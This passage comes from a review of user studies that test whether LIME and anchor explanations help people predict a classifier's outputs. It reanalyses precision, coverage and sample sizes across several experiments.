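| Second picture | 1 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

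Before seeing any explanation, the students had the following results.

| Task | Precision | Coverage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Recidivism | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| First picture | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| Second picture | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people reach high precision more consistently with anchors, and with less effort. The results mostly support this. Precision with anchors never fell below 87%, while with LIME it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. But students with LIME had higher coverage in all six comparisons and higher precision in two of them (adult with two explanations and recidivism with one).

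Students with anchors were faster every time. On the adult data with two explanations, students with LIME took 3.6 times as long, and many students said that combining LIME's weights was harder than applying anchors. This supports the earlier suspicion that counting terms understates the effort LIME requires. However, students with anchors also chose "I don't know" more often, which may explain part of the difference because that answer may take less time than working out a prediction.

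The samples were small. Every coverage figure for LIME and anchors on the two tabular data sets matches a whole number of predictions out of 130, the total that 13 students with ten inputs each would produce. The perfect precision with one anchor on the adult data is therefore based on about 56 predictions. Even if these were independent, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.94. With two explanations, LIME's precision was 2.5 points higher than that of anchors, a difference of two or three predictions. The difference in coverage, 102 inputs for LIME and 81 for anchors, is harder to attribute to chance.

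### People overextend LIME explanations

With one LIME explanation on the adult data, students made predictions for 89% of the inputs, and nearly a third of those predictions were wrong. The simulated user that applies LIME to every input had a precision of about 80% on the same data. The students did worse even though they abstained on some inputs, so they either failed to recognize where the explanation was unreliable or made mistakes in applying it. They may also have seen a worse explanation than average.

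For the first picture, seeing a LIME explanation made students much more willing to predict but no more accurate. They answered 71.5% of the questions instead of 39.8%, and their precision fell from 61.5% to 57.5%.

The students also did not resemble the simulated user with a tuned confidence threshold, which covered at most 22% of the adult data and 17% of the recidivism data. The students predicted far more often, and their precision was unstable. With a second LIME explanation, it rose by 22 points on the adult data and fell by 25 points on the recidivism data. These opposite changes suggest that the particular explanations and test inputs mattered more than the number of explanations.

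*Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies in which non-experts drew conclusions about the whole model from local explanations, or inferred more from an explanation than it supported. The 2018 results suggest that people with some machine-learning training do this too.

### Why one anchor gave such high coverage

Students with one anchor made predictions for 43.1% of the adult inputs and 24.6% of the recidivism inputs. The simulated user's highest average coverage for any of the three models was 10.7% on adult and 6.8% on recidivism, so the students' coverage was roughly four times as high.

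One possible reason is that the students had already seen ten predictions. A simulated user relies only on the explanation, whereas the students had made predictions for most inputs before they saw an explanation. But on the adult data, those early predictions were right only 55% of the time. If the anchor had applied to 10% of the inputs and always been right, and the students had relied on their earlier impressions for another 33%, their precision would have been about 65%, not 100%. On the recidivism data, where the early predictions were right 83% of the time, the examples could account for much more of the coverage, especially if students kept only their surest guesses.

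The anchors may also have been unusually broad. They had at most five conditions, while the simulated average may include much longer rules. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how they chose the explanations for the study, or how many test inputs satisfied each anchor.

A broad anchor can also help with inputs it doesn't cover. A student who reads "never married, predict ≤ 50K" may infer that the model predicts "> 50K" for married people. The rule doesn't imply this, and the simulated user would abstain, but the inference can still be useful. If the model's predictions are evenly split between two classes, and an anchor has coverage c and precision p, the share of uncovered inputs in the opposite class is

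(0.5 − c(1 − p)) / (1 − c).

Reversing an anchor means predicting the opposite class for inputs it doesn't cover. If the model predicts two classes equally often and the anchor's precision is 0.95, the reversed rule has an accuracy of 0.80 on those inputs when the anchor covers 40% of all inputs, but only 0.55 when it covers 10%. Reversing a narrow anchor is therefore little better than guessing at random.

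Recording whether each input satisfied the anchor would help separate these possibilities. It would also test the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that students knew to choose "I don't know" when an input wasn't covered. High precision is consistent with that claim, but the averages don't establish it.

Seeing an anchor made students more cautious. On the recidivism data, their coverage fell from 63.5% with no explanation to 24.6% after one anchor. For every 100 inputs, they went from about 53 right and 11 wrong predictions to about 24 right and one wrong. A simulated user's coverage can't fall this way because it is zero until the user sees an explanation.

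### What the second anchor added

A second anchor raised students' coverage on both data sets, as it does for the simulated user. Their precision fell by only two points on the recidivism data, but on the adult data it fell from 100% to 87.4%. On the adult data, students shown two LIME explanations had higher precision and coverage than students shown two anchors.

If the test inputs in the two rounds were similar, students made about 19 more predictions per 100 adult inputs with the second anchor, of which 11 were right and eight were wrong. These extra predictions had a precision of about 0.59, close to what students had achieved without explanations.

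The anchor's own errors probably can't explain this. A rule with a precision of 0.95 that covered half of all inputs would be wrong on only 2.5 of every 100 inputs. Unless the second anchor's precision on real people was well below its target, students must have applied the rules wrongly or made predictions where neither rule applied. Even when rules specify where they apply, a reader who has two of them and some examples may feel able to make predictions beyond them.

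The simulated experiments can show how the errors of several anchors combine, but they can't reproduce this extra confidence. The human evidence on it is limited, because the 2018 study showed each student only two explanations, one after the other. The study also had no group that went through the same rounds without explanations, so some changes between rounds could come from practice.

### When people have to answer

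Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict a neural network's outputs on movie reviews or the adult data, before and after seeing explanations, and did not let them abstain. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and ten returned for a second test with a new data set and explanation method.

In the *forward* test, one of two kinds used, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

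In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input. They answered once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

Hase and Bansal also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The study covered LIME, anchors and three other methods: one compared an input with typical examples, one showed small changes that would reverse the prediction, and one combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy for LIME and anchors, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

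| Results grouped by | LIME | Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult data, both tests | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Movie reviews, both tests | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Forward test, both kinds of data | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Counterfactual test, both kinds of data | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

Only LIME on the adult data produced a clear improvement. Its lead over anchors there is 6.2 points, with an interval of about 12 points either side if the two estimates are independent. This uncertainty weakens the sharp contrast that the review *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) draws with studies in which anchors helped people more.

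The two studies also reward different things. Suppose an anchor applies to a share c of the inputs, people who use it there are right with probability p, and they would otherwise have been right with probability g. If they have to answer every time and the anchor doesn't affect their other answers, it raises their accuracy by

c · (p − g).

With c = 0.10, p = 0.95 and g = 0.71 (the average accuracy on the adult data before explanations), the gain is 2.4 points, much too small for this study to detect. Sixteen anchors would cover more inputs, but that would help only if people remembered the rules.

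Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every time so that the test wouldn't favor very narrow explanations. But this removes the benefit of knowing when not to predict, which is the main advantage claimed for anchors. In one of the movie-review tests, for example, the anchor for a positive prediction was the word "bittersweet", and the altered review replaced that word with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so it gave no reason to expect either output, but participants had to choose one.

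The 2018 results show how much the choice of design could matter. The table below converts them into approximate numbers of right and wrong predictions per 100 inputs. The last column gives the accuracy expected if students had tossed a coin instead of choosing "I don't know".

| Data set | Explanations | Right | Wrong | Accuracy with coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | None | 44 | 36 | 54% |
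| Adult | One LIME | 61 | 28 | 66% |
| Adult | One anchor | 43 | 0 | 72% |
| Adult | Two LIME | 71 | 8 | 81% |
| Adult | Two anchors | 54 | 8 | 73% |
| Recidivism | None | 53 | 11 | 71% |
| Recidivism | One LIME | 54 | 1 | 77% |
| Recidivism | One anchor | 24 | 1 | 62% |
| Recidivism | Two LIME | 46 | 17 | 64% |
| Recidivism | Two anchors | 43 | 2 | 71% |

When coin tosses replace the answers students didn't give, each method leads in two of the four comparisons. Showing one anchor on the recidivism data looks worse than showing no explanation, although students who used the anchor made hardly any errors. If forced to answer, students would probably have done better than chance on some of the inputs they left unanswered, so the last column is a pessimistic estimate.

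The number of explanations also differed. Participants in the Hase and Bansal forward test saw 16, enough to notice that education or marriage often pushes the prediction the same way. They could then have built a rough model of the whole classifier. Such a model applies the local explanations beyond the cases they are meant to cover, but it may work well on the adult data, where Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a single sparse linear model predicted new outputs better than sets of local ones did. Hase and Bansal did not use submodular pick, partly because it doesn't suit all five methods, and they note that LIME and anchors might do better with it.

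### A later test on unfamiliar text

Patterns in text can be harder to generalize. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared LIME, anchors and SHAP on three black-box detectors that classify a document as written by a person or by a language model. The study followed the forward test of Hase and Bansal with 36 students who had a background in computer science, 12 for each method.

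| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rating: "will help me predict" (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 2.84 |

Each method's figures correspond to 216 predictions. Students who saw LIME explanations got 21 fewer right afterward, and their accuracy fell for all three detectors. Students who saw anchors got one more right. The drop for LIME was statistically significant (p = 0.006), although the test treats repeated answers from the same student as independent.

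The result for LIME may reflect the same mistake as in the "not bad" example from movie reviews. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest it could also be because LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word.

The anchors in this study were weaker than those in the 2018 experiments. Anchors took so long to compute for these detectors that the researchers lowered the target precision to 0.75 and limited the number of samples. But they also chose pairs of documents with similar explanations, showing students the explanation for one document and testing them on the other. This should have made the explanations apply to the test documents more often than to random ones.

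The results for individual detectors suggest that coverage may have mattered. For one detector, the paired documents shared an average of 0.89 anchors, and accuracy with anchors rose from 0.708 to 0.764. For the other two, the averages were 0.33 and 0.28, and accuracy rose by one point for the first and fell by six points for the second. None of these changes was significant, and each is based on only 72 predictions.

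### Choosing which explanations people see

Unlike these three studies, the 2016 LIME paper by Ribeiro and his co-authors tested submodular pick against random pick. Workers recruited online had to decide which of two text classifiers would work better on new data. Each person saw explanations of six documents, with six words in each explanation, and the researchers repeated every setting with 100 people. Submodular pick greatly improved people's choices compared with random pick, and LIME did better than the greedy baseline under both pick methods.

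This result agrees with the simulated experiment on choosing between random forests, and it suggests that selecting which explanations to show helps real readers when they see only a few. But the workers never predicted an output for a new document, so the test didn't measure whether submodular pick raises their coverage or keeps their precision high.

Sharma and colleagues ran a more limited test for MAIRE. People saw only the words in an explanation, without the document, and had to infer the class. The test used ten movie reviews and ten newsgroup posts, with 25 people judging each text. On the reviews, agreement with the black-box model was 0.66 for LIME, 0.62 for anchors and 0.67 for MAIRE. On the posts, it was 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75, in the same order.

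A reader who sees "awful", "boring" and "worst" can guess that a review is negative without learning anything about the classifier. People also had to infer the class of the same document the explanation came from, so the test doesn't measure how well they apply an explanation to other documents. They could answer "can not infer", but Sharma and colleagues counted this as an error, which penalizes short explanations. In their examples, anchors listed about four words and the other methods about ten.

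### Preferences are a poor substitute

People's opinions about which explanations help them don't reliably match their performance, although asking for opinions would be easier than measuring performance. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, students rated LIME the most useful method, although it was the only one that made their predictions worse. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they would answer correctly.

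In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The two who expected to do better with LIME were more precise with anchors. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied than none. The chess tutor in that study gave some learners empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous." This criticism applies only partly to the 2018 poll, which compared two real methods, but it is a reason to give the students' predictions more weight than their preferences.

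Making better decisions is also different from predicting the model better. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, and gave different groups different kinds of help. Decisions were no more accurate with explanations based on feature weights than with the other kinds of help, which included rules. As in the comparison with fraud analysts, participants who had AI help could already see the model's output, so the study doesn't show which explanations would have let them predict it.
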